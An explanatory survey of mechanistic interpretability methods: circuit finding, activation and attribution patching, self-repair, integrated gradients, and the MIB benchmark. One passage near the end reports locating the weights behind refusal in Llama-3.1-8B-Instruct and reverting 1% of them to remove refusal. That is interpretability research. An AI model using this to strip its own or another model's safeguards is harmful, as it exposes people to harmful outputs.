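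The first three heads, which Wang and colleagues named "name movers", put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers multiplied early representations of names by the heads' value and output matrices. The matching name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend mainly to the second "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Tracing back another step, they found four heads at the second "John" that supply the information that the name is a repeat. This information was mostly about position. Changing the position it pointed to had at least 88% of the effect of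 patching the layer 7 and 8 heads, while changing only the name had less than 8%.

The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the other heads' outputs with their averages, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

The explanation also predicts that if the model detects repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the circuit captures something real, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also didn't fully work out what the heads do on these sentences.

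### Two switches and a light

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run, whereas Wang and colleagues put corrupted activations into a clean one. The two methods can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why using logic gates, which we can picture as two switches wired to a light. Both switches are on in the clean state and off in the corrupted state.

| | Either switch is enough | Both switches are needed |
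|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one switch in the clean state | Light stays on | Light goes out |
| Restore one switch in the corrupted state | Light comes on | Light stays off |

If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one after both have been corrupted recovers the behaviour. A researcher who only corrupts components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If both components are needed, corrupting either one removes the behaviour, but restoring just one does not recover it, so a researcher who only restores components one at a time would miss them both.

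If corrupting an activation breaks the behaviour, the activation was necessary, given that everything else stayed intact. If restoring an activation repairs the behaviour, it was sufficient, given whatever the corrupted run still had in common with the clean one. A null result from either test doesn't show that the activation is irrelevant. Restoring one head may not repair the behaviour when a later head depends on an earlier one and both are needed, and corrupting one head may not break the behaviour when another head duplicates it.

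Restoring also tends to favour late activations. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron detects the combination and raises "Prize". Restoring the neuron is enough to recover the answer, because its clean value already reflects what the head did. Restoring the head alone does not recover the answer if "Peace" is still corrupted. A successful restoration therefore shows that the information was present at that point, but not which components produced it. This limit also applies to causal tracing, and is one reason Meng and colleagues needed a further experiment that held the MLP outputs fixed.

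### Later layers compensate

Wang and colleagues found the first arrangement, where either switch is enough, in their own circuit. To check that they hadn't overlooked any name movers, they removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started to write "Mary" instead. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. In the undisturbed model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. The rest did other things, such as one that copied the subject of the clause, which is the wrong answer.

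They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so might reward spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. For most prompts and layers, the damage from ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also disrupts whatever depends on that layer.

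Later layers made up the difference in two ways. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its own contribution to the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally push the top token's logit down, also pushed less hard once the layer supporting that token was removed. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were also very regular. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed.

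A small ablation effect can therefore mean either that a component has little influence on the output or that a later response compensates for its removal. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output that is the sum of a component *x* and a later response to it, in two cases where the total effect of *x* is zero. In the first, the response is always −*x*, so the component never affects the output and the null result is correct. In the second, the response is zero until someone removes *x*, and then supplies the same value, so the component produced the entire output before the ablation.

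Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens for single heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit directly, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Experiments have found self-repair in many later-layer heads, across several model families and sizes. It was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

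Some self-repair happens without backup components. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no head or MLP block comes after them. This happens because the final normalisation scales up everything that remains when removing a head reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

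Another part of the compensation comes from a few neurons that cancel the head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP block often made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differed between prompts, so there is no fixed set to monitor.

Models can compensate for ablated components, even though such damage never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this self-repair may happen because each layer improves, where it can, on the answer so far in the residual stream. If one head fails to do a job, the signal that the job is needed remains, and a later head can respond to it. They also list evidence against this idea, such as the apparent lack of self-repair for heads that copy information from the previous token. Some self-repair may be an accident of ablation, which can put the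 network into states that no input would produce.

Compensation by backup heads does only limited harm to circuit finding. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head whose measured effect shrinks by 70% may still stand out. Ablation is most likely to miss borderline heads, heads with unusually good backups, and the backups themselves, which do little until another component fails.

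### Causes that a single test cannot find

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough. Mueller's 2024 paper *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that interventions systematically miss such causes. Interventions rest on the philosopher David Lewis's idea that, in the version Mueller and colleagues quote, an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. An event with two sufficient causes therefore depends on neither. Mueller adds that, in a network, A may affect B and B may affect the output without A affecting the output. A circuit that researchers assemble link by link can therefore include links that make no difference to the behaviour.

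Self-repair differs slightly from ordinary overdetermination because the backup is idle in the undisturbed run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original layer or the components that compensate for its removal are responsible for the output. They suggest looking to Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which lets one hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. Removing the name movers while holding the backup heads at their idle values should reveal the name movers' contribution. This method fails for two switches that are both on when either can keep the light on by itself, so one has to turn off both.

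It makes sense to keep the backup heads inactive when explaining how the model produced a particular answer, but they have to be allowed to change in response when predicting the effect of deleting the name mover heads.

Wang and colleagues proposed a test for missing backups, called completeness. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model when researchers remove the same heads from both. A circuit with only one of two redundant parts passes a faithfulness test but fails this one when that part is removed. Their own circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Faithfulness alone would have been a poor guide, because a smaller circuit without the backups or the two opposing heads came within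 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of heads for redundancy is impossible, since their number grows exponentially. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, narrow the search by starting from heads that researchers already know about. For each other head *u*, they measure the effect of ablating it twice, once with the known set *S* in place and once with *S* removed:

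score(u) = E(effect of ablating u after removing S) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact model)

An effect here is the change in the logits of every token in the vocabulary. *E* measures its size as the variance of those changes, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over prompts, so the method can be used without knowing the right answer. In the two-switch example, turning off the second switch does nothing while the first is on but puts out the light once the first is off, so the second switch gets a high score. A head scores about zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions.

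The second measurement is essential because, as Gong and colleagues prove, a completely idle backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head on every measurement of that head in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

The test used GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the known set and the eight backups as the heads to find. The logit difference on the test prompts started at 2.57, and removing the name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.941). The best score that used only the intact model had an AUC of 0.665, and measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.758.

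The control experiments are fairly convincing. Removing other sets of three heads at similar depths that did similar damage gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the method wasn't simply responding to damage. Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the eight top-ranked heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead.

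Adding those eight heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Incompleteness measures how differently the circuit and the model respond to losing the name movers. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the name movers were removed lowered it more, to 0.18, even though those heads matched the known backups less well. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't show that researchers have found the right heads.

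The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random ones, but it beat adding the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five. The method also needs a known set to start from, so it can complete a circuit but can't find one from scratch.

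### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the model there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that treats an MLP block's second matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the block's internal activation at the end of a name such as "Space Needle". ROME finds a value that would make the model answer "Paris", then makes a small change to the matrix so that the key retrieves that value. The edits worked best at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that facts are stored there.

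That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually make their edits, but edits at those layers still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of editing it was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

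One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases, and with another model, another dataset and other editing methods.

They also tried to make editing more like tracing. Tracing results best predicted editing success when the task was to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject's name, as in tracing. Even then, they explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success than the choice of layer did.

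One explanation is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing identifies where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing tests where a change would best alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others added. A successful edit therefore shows that a change at that location is sufficient to produce a new answer, but not that the old answer came from there.

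Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit to the activations at a given location. In their example, the evidence for one location looked strong, but the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model for the behaviour. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded at the edited location.

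*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation on different grounds. It argues that some methods select components that have a large direct effect on the answer but only convert a fact into the required output format. After an edit to these components, the model can still produce the old fact when the question is asked in another form, and a little retraining restores it. Edits to the components that first retrieve the fact were more robust to both changes in question form and retraining.

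These findings are compatible, because Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether an edit worked, while *Mechanistic Unlearning* measured whether it lasted. Locating a behaviour before changing it, as Zhang and colleagues propose, may therefore still be worthwhile. But an edit can support a claim about where a behaviour is located only if researchers also try equally strong edits elsewhere and find that they work less well.

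## Gradient estimates of intervention effects

Testing equally strong interventions in other places takes a lot of compute, because patching requires a separate run of the network for each place. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks in total, but 36,864 MLP neurons, each with its own activation at every token position. Patching each of these activations separately on a 15-token prompt would take more than half a million runs. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

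### Attribution patching

Let *f*(*h*) be the logit difference as a function of one activation *h*, with everything after *h* recomputing as usual. The effect of patching that activation is *f*(h_base) − *f*(h_source). This is the same order of subtraction as in the indirect effect, so a positive effect means that the base value supported the right answer. A Taylor expansion around the base value gives

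f(h_source) = f(h_base) + (h_source − h_base) · ∂f/∂h + higher-order terms

Dropping the higher-order terms and rearranging gives the formula for attribution patching, with the gradient taken at h_base:

f(h_base) − f(h_source) ≈ (h_base − h_source) · ∂f/∂h

Backpropagation computes the derivative of one output with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. A researcher therefore needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, whether there are 156 units or a million.

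The name dates from 2023, but Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the method is the same as input-times-gradient, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017. The estimate is exact when *f* is a straight line, as in direct logit attribution, where the reference is zero.

To estimate the effect of restoring an activation in a corrupted run, one takes the gradient in the corrupted run. Northeastern's *Week 5*, university course notes on causal localisation, presents the method this way. It recommends using gradients to narrow down the candidates and then actually patching the best ones.

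### When the gradient is flat

Attribution patching assumes that the slope at the base value continues all the way to the source value. Suppose instead that the output is *f*(*h*) = min(*h*, 1), which rises with *h* until *h* reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the base value is 3 and the source value is 0, the true effect is

min(3, 1) − min(0, 1) = 1

The slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives (3 − 0) × 0 = 0. Taking the gradient at the source value doesn't solve the problem, because the slope there is 1 and the estimate becomes 3.

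Transformers have many regions where gradients are close to zero. As a position's attention score changes, its attention weight *A* changes at the rate *A*(1 − *A*), which is 0.25 when *A* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *A* is 0.99. Judged by its gradient, a head that already puts nearly all its attention on "Mary" can therefore seem insensitive to its query, even if a large change to the query would move its attention to "John".

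Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the slope at one end with the average slope along the way:

IG = (h_base − h_source) · (average of ∂f/∂h on the straight line from h_source to h_base)

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the true effect of 1. This always works for a single activation, because adding up a function's slope between two points gives the change in the function.

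In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few evenly spaced points. Attribution patching is equivalent to using one point, the base value. In the example, the estimate is 0.6 with five points and 0.9 with ten.

The 2026 paper *When Attribution Patching Lies* instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. A correction that used only the curvature at the base value wouldn't help here, because min(*h*, 1) has no curvature at *h* = 3.

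Now suppose that the source value is 2. The true effect is min(3, 1) − min(2, 1) = 0. Integrated gradients also give 0, as does attribution patching, which is now correct. Only the source value has changed, but the activation now accounts for none of the output instead of all of it. A better gradient method can't help us choose between these answers, because each is correct for its own reference value.

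### Integrated gradients inside a network

Researchers move the input embeddings gradually from the source prompt to the base prompt, so that all the activations change together, and average the gradients along the way. Interpolating each activation separately would require separate runs for each one, which gradient estimates are meant to avoid.

They can score either components or the connections between them. As *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) explains, node attribution patching scores individual components, while edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the directed pathways that link them. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

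EAP(u → v) = (output of u in base run − output of u in source run) · ∂f/∂(input of v)

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to approximate path patching, just as attribution patching does for activation patching. EAP-IG (Hanna et al., 2024) replaces the gradient in EAP's formula with the average gradient along the path between the two prompts, which corrects for regions where the gradient is near zero.

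The version of EAP-IG for components has a small mathematical flaw, because an activation doesn't usually move in a straight line when the input does. Suppose the input *x* goes from 0 to 1, the activation is *h* = *x*², and the output is *h*². The output changes by 1, but the gradient with respect to *h* averages 2/3, so the method gives the activation a score of only 2/3. A variant called conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change over that step, which gives the correct total. Arora and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely on real transformers, so the flaw seems to matter little in practice.

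More importantly, moving all the activations together can give a nonzero score to activations that have no effect when patched alone. In the earlier example, a light stays on if either of two switches is on. Its state is min(*a* + *b*, 1), with both switches at 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run. Patching either switch alone has no effect, and the gradient at the base values is zero. But if both switches move together from 0 to 1, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to each switch over the first half of the path, so each gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to the total change in the output, a property of integrated gradients called completeness.

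Integrated gradients can therefore give credit to redundant components that single patches miss. That credit is not an estimate of the effect of patching one of those components alone, which in this case is zero.

EAP-IG can still identify the same locations as activation patching. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that affect its choice between sooner and later rewards. EAP-IG ranked layer 24 highest, followed by layers 31 to 35. Activation patching on a different set of prompts ranked the attention block in layer 24 first, followed by the MLP blocks in layers 35 and 31. However, whole blocks are coarse units, and agreement on individual neurons would be a harder test.

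### Repairs to the backward pass

Other methods still use a single gradient but compute it differently. One of the two corrections that AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) makes to attribution patching applies to queries and keys. It recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched values and uses a gradient only for the rest of the network, so the estimate can capture a large change in a head's attention even where the gradient is almost zero.

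The second fix in AtP* addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If these are +2 and −2, a small error in either estimate can hide the component or make it look important. AtP* repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the results, which makes components whose effects usually cancel stand out.

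GIM, the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), also targets saturated attention. During the backward pass, it halves the attention scores before applying the softmax, which makes the weights more even. When a head divides its attention 99 to 1 between two positions, this raises the softmax derivative from about 0.01 to about 0.04.

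Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes more of the backward pass. It aims to conserve credit, so that the total stays the same from one layer to the next. To do this, it treats several changing quantities as constants:

- It holds the normalisation scale at its observed value.
- It treats a neuron's nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, the ratio of output to input.
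- It holds the attention weights fixed, so credit passes only through the values that a head copies.
- Where the network multiplies two signals together, it gives each half the credit.

The second rule corrects for saturation only when the source value is 0. For example, min(*h*, 1) outputs 1 at *h* = 3, so RelP uses a slope of 1/3. With a source value of 0, the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. With a source value of 2, the score is (3 − 2) × 1/3 = 1/3, although the true effect is 0.

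The first rule involves a similar compromise. In the earlier two-number example, one component wrote (3, 0) to the stream, another wrote (0, 4), and the logit was the stream's first number divided by its length.

| Component | True effect, compared with zero | Ordinary gradient | Scale held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| (0, 4) | −0.4 | −0.38 | 0 |

Holding the normalisation scale fixed again misses the second component's effect. The ordinary gradient estimates sum to zero because rescaling the whole residual stream doesn't change the normalised output.

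The third rule misses any component that works by changing where a later head attends. In the circuit for "Mary", the heads in layers 7 and 8 work this way, by altering the name movers' queries. AttnLRP, a related method, passes some credit back through queries and keys. EAP-IG and RelP can select quite different circuits for the same behaviour, which is unsurprising given such different rules.

### Zero attention as a reference

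Researchers have also applied integrated gradients to attention weights. Hao and colleagues scaled one head's weights from zero to their actual values while leaving the other heads unchanged. In October 2026, Ouyang, Chen and Epps argued in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* that zero is not a neutral starting point for this calculation.

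When one head's weights are zero, the other heads still contribute to the output, so each head's scores start from a different reference output. The input can also bypass the attention block through the residual stream (also called a skip connection) and affect the output even if every weight is zero. A positive score therefore measures a change relative to a model that may already favour some answer.

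Completeness still holds for each head, so its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with that head's attention weights set to zero. But that sum does not measure the head's contribution relative to a model that has no information. The softmax also can never produce all-zero weights, because its outputs sum to one.

Ouyang and colleagues solve the problem by building a model with one attention head and no skip connection around it, so that setting the weights to zero always gives the same output. Their model is a small classifier that detects when people switch tasks, using eye and head movements recorded by smart glasses, and it performed well without additional heads or the skip connection. Making the same changes to an existing language model would break it. Even in their classifier, the later layers may favour one class when they receive no input, so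 the constant reference output may not be neutral.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, provides a common test for the many available methods. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables that activations represent. The circuit track uses the two-name task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can select the right option, and science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Not every model is tested on every task, so there are 12 pairings of model and task.

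A method has to rank a model's components or edges by importance. The benchmark then keeps the top *k* units as they are, gives all the others their values from a source run, and records the logit difference *m*. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

faithfulness(k) = (m with top k kept − m with none kept) / (m with all kept − m with none kept)

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, which falls to −3.5 when every unit has its source value. A circuit that reaches 2.1 has a faithfulness of (2.1 + 3.5) / 7, or 0.8.

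The benchmark computes this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the units. Its main score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. A second score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Methods score well on CPR by finding units that push the model's output toward the right answer, while circuits score well on CMD by behaving like the full model.

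*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying a unit with a strong negative effect. If the method ranks units by the magnitude of their effects, it will include that unit in a small circuit, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens its CMD. The objection has some merit, but CPR has the opposite problem, because a method can raise its CPR by leaving out units that normally reduce the model's performance.

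A 2025 competition used the benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits.

### Learning a nested ranking

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues released in September 2026, learns its ranking through repeated interventions. Every unit has a score, which starts at zero. Each training step goes as follows:

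1. Choose a pair of prompts and a random budget *k*, the number of units to keep.
2. Add the same constant to every score, and pass the results through a sigmoid function to get weights between 0 and 1. Choose the constant so that the weights sum to *k*.
3. Run the base prompt, setting each unit to a mixture of the value it would compute and its value in the source run. A unit with a weight of 0.7 keeps 70% of its own value.
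4. Measure the logit difference, and use its gradient to adjust the scores so that it rises.

Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Every weight rises with the budget and the order never changes, so each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. Older methods that learn which units to keep usually train a separate selection for each circuit size.

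Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, this method's expected scores rank the units as integrated gradients would if the average gave most weight to the middle of the path. Later steps improve on that ranking because each gradient comes from a run in which the method has already patched the units it has scored as less important. Without this learning, the method's average CPR for components fell from 2.06 to 1.33, about the same as for ordinary integrated gradients.

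In September 2026, the version for edges ranked first on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every pairing of task and model, by 46% to 343%. The leaderboard accepts new entries, so this ranking may change.

### What a score of 5.6 means

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. In the example above, a faithfulness of 5.6 would mean a logit difference of 35.7, about ten times the full model's. Circuits like this show which units support the right answer once the opposing ones are removed, but they reproduce the model's normal behaviour poorly.

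Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because the logit difference has no upper limit, so a huge value at one circuit size can make up for failures at others. They also object that the score gives little weight to small circuits, which are usually the most interesting. Circuits with up to 10% of the units account for less than a tenth of the range, while a random ranking gets about 0.25 merely because the curve has to reach 1 when the circuit contains every unit.

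They propose another measure, compactness, which is how often a circuit ranks the base answer above the source answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Going from 0.1% to 1% of the units therefore counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The table shows averages for rankings of components on the benchmark's validation prompts.

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
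| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 100–1,000 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Patching each component separately | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

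Matryoshka Attribution has a large lead on CPR but scores almost the same as ten-point integrated gradients on compactness. For edges, the standard version averaged 0.83 on compactness, compared with about 0.93 for EAP-IG. Choosing small budgets more often during training closed most of that gap.

Much of the method's lead on CPR seems to come from its training objective. When Arora and colleagues trained it on ten tasks to minimise CMD instead of maximising the logit difference, its average CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.96, while compactness stayed at 0.52. The method is still impressive because it needs few passes, but its CPR lead of 5.6 to 1.95 overstates how much better it is at finding the units that matter.

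Integrated gradients outscore the real patches that they are supposed to estimate. This may be because the benchmark patches many units at once, whereas patching one unit at a time misses redundant units, as in the two-switch example. Restoring one component at a time in the source run scored even worse, about the same as a random ranking.

The results also support the concern about RelP's fixed attention weights. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, RelP's CPR was 0.25, no better than random. Letting gradients pass through queries and keys raised it to 1.41. But the same change lowered the score from 1.11 to 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B, so it is not a general solution. AtP* always scored within 0.03 of the version without its repairs, although CPR may undervalue a method that discards the sign of an effect.

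Strong and weak methods ranked attention heads similarly and disagreed mostly about MLP blocks. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that attribution patching worked much better for attention than for MLPs. One exception among the heads was 9.6 in GPT-2 small, a name mover. Matryoshka Attribution and AttnLRP ranked it highly, but integrated gradients and even separate patches placed it among the least important heads. Wang and colleagues had found a large direct effect for this head using sentences with unrelated names, so the choice of source prompt might explain the difference.

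### From activations to weights

Arora and colleagues also used their method to find which weights make a chat model refuse harmful requests. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model, mixing the two models' weights instead of activations from two prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the scores based on a judge model's ratings of the answers.

Returning 1% of the weights, chosen by a learned ranking, to their earlier values raised the model's score on a test of harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0. Its score on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. When a variant of integrated gradients was used to choose the 1% instead, the harmfulness score reached only 59.5, and the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.7 to 47.5. The learned ranking was better at separating refusal from other abilities. This is evidence that changing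 the weights it selected is enough to remove refusal, though changing other small sets of weights might also have been enough.

### Zero ablation changes the comparison

All the benchmark results so far replace activations with those from a source prompt. Arora and colleagues repeated their experiments replacing activations with zero, both when computing the rankings and when testing them. Matryoshka Attribution still did well. The gradient methods that had been strong under patching did much worse, though AttnLRP clearly outperformed expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path.

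The task differs between the two replacements. Source activations carry evidence for the wrong answer, so the model almost always prefers that answer when every unit is patched with them. Setting every unit to zero removes evidence for both answers, so the model's preference is close to chance. AttnLRP's advantage makes some sense, because it shares several rules with RelP, which in effect uses zero as the baseline for nonlinear functions.

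The change also affected which units the methods found. Earlier work had identified MLP neurons important for arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B by intervening on them. When zero was the reference, Matryoshka Attribution recovered these neurons much less consistently across tasks. On a task about months, it ranked many of them highly with one training algorithm but not with another.

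## Experiments that change the reference value, the contrast prompt or the output measure

Suppose a model's output is the sum of what two heads write. Head A writes 5 on every prompt. Head B writes 2 on the current prompt and 0 on average, so the output on the current prompt is 7. The table shows the effect of replacing each head's value, calculated as the original output minus the output after the replacement.

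| Replacement value | Effect of head A | Effect of head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| The head's average | 0 | 2 |
| Its value on a prompt where B writes −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Its value on a prompt where B writes 3 | 0 | −1 |

With zero as the reference, head A matters most. With any other reference it has no effect, while head B's effect can double or turn negative. These results are all correct, but they measure different things. The first row shows the effect of deleting each head. The second shows how far each head's behaviour on this prompt departs from its usual behaviour, and the last two show how much each head contributes to the difference between the output on this prompt and the output on one other prompt.

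In a real transformer, later layers also react to the replacement value, often in ways that simple sums can't predict. This may be partly why Matryoshka Attribution ranked units differently when zero replaced the source activations.

### What each replacement removes

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output on prompt *x* into two parts:

output(x) = average output + deviation(x)

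Zero ablation removes both the average output and the deviation from it, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the example, head A's output consists entirely of its average and head B's entirely of deviation. The other common replacements differ in what they substitute for the part they remove.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | Later layers may rarely have met a zero there |
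| Average | Whatever varies across the averaged prompts | Whatever those prompts have in common |
| Value from a random prompt | Information about the current prompt | Information about the other prompt |
| Value from a matched prompt | What differs between the two prompts | Everything they share, plus evidence for the rival answer |
| Noise added to some words' embeddings | Some of the information about those words | The rest of it, plus the noise |
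| Optimal constant | All information about the current prompt | The fixed value that does the least damage |

Noise is the hardest of these reference values to interpret because it is unclear how much information survives. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used in causal tracing.

Park and colleagues had to choose between zero and mean ablation when they studied heads that became active after a model had learned to reason step by step. In a pilot on competition mathematics problems (AMC), they replaced the outputs of five of these heads with their averages, then did the same for five heads from the original model's circuit. Each change lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They used zero ablation in their main experiments because the problems varied so much in length and content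 that a suitable average was hard to construct.

Zero ablation separated the two groups of heads, but not consistently. On AMC, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. On AIME 2024, another competition, it fell from 30.0 to 26.6 without the reasoning heads, or about one problem in 30, and didn't change without the original model's heads. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered the score to 0 on all four benchmarks. This suggests that the model depends on something these heads output on every prompt, which could be tested by replacing their outputs with their average values. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when they are removed completely.

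Choosing a reference value for its clearer contrast is risky. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the safer approach of running its main experiments with zero ablation and then repeating them with averages instead of zeros.

### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing an activation can damage a model's performance. The replacement can delete information that later layers needed or give them false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, if a head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about Alice, later layers may treat the current sentence as if it were about Alice. They may also receive contradictory signals of a kind that never occurred in training.

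To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of *a* that minimises E[loss(model with the component set to a, original model)]

The loss measures how far the predictions move from the original ones, and *E* averages it over prompts. Researchers find *a*\* by starting from the component's average and improving it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the current prompt can have a lower expected loss than *a*\*, even a random one, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

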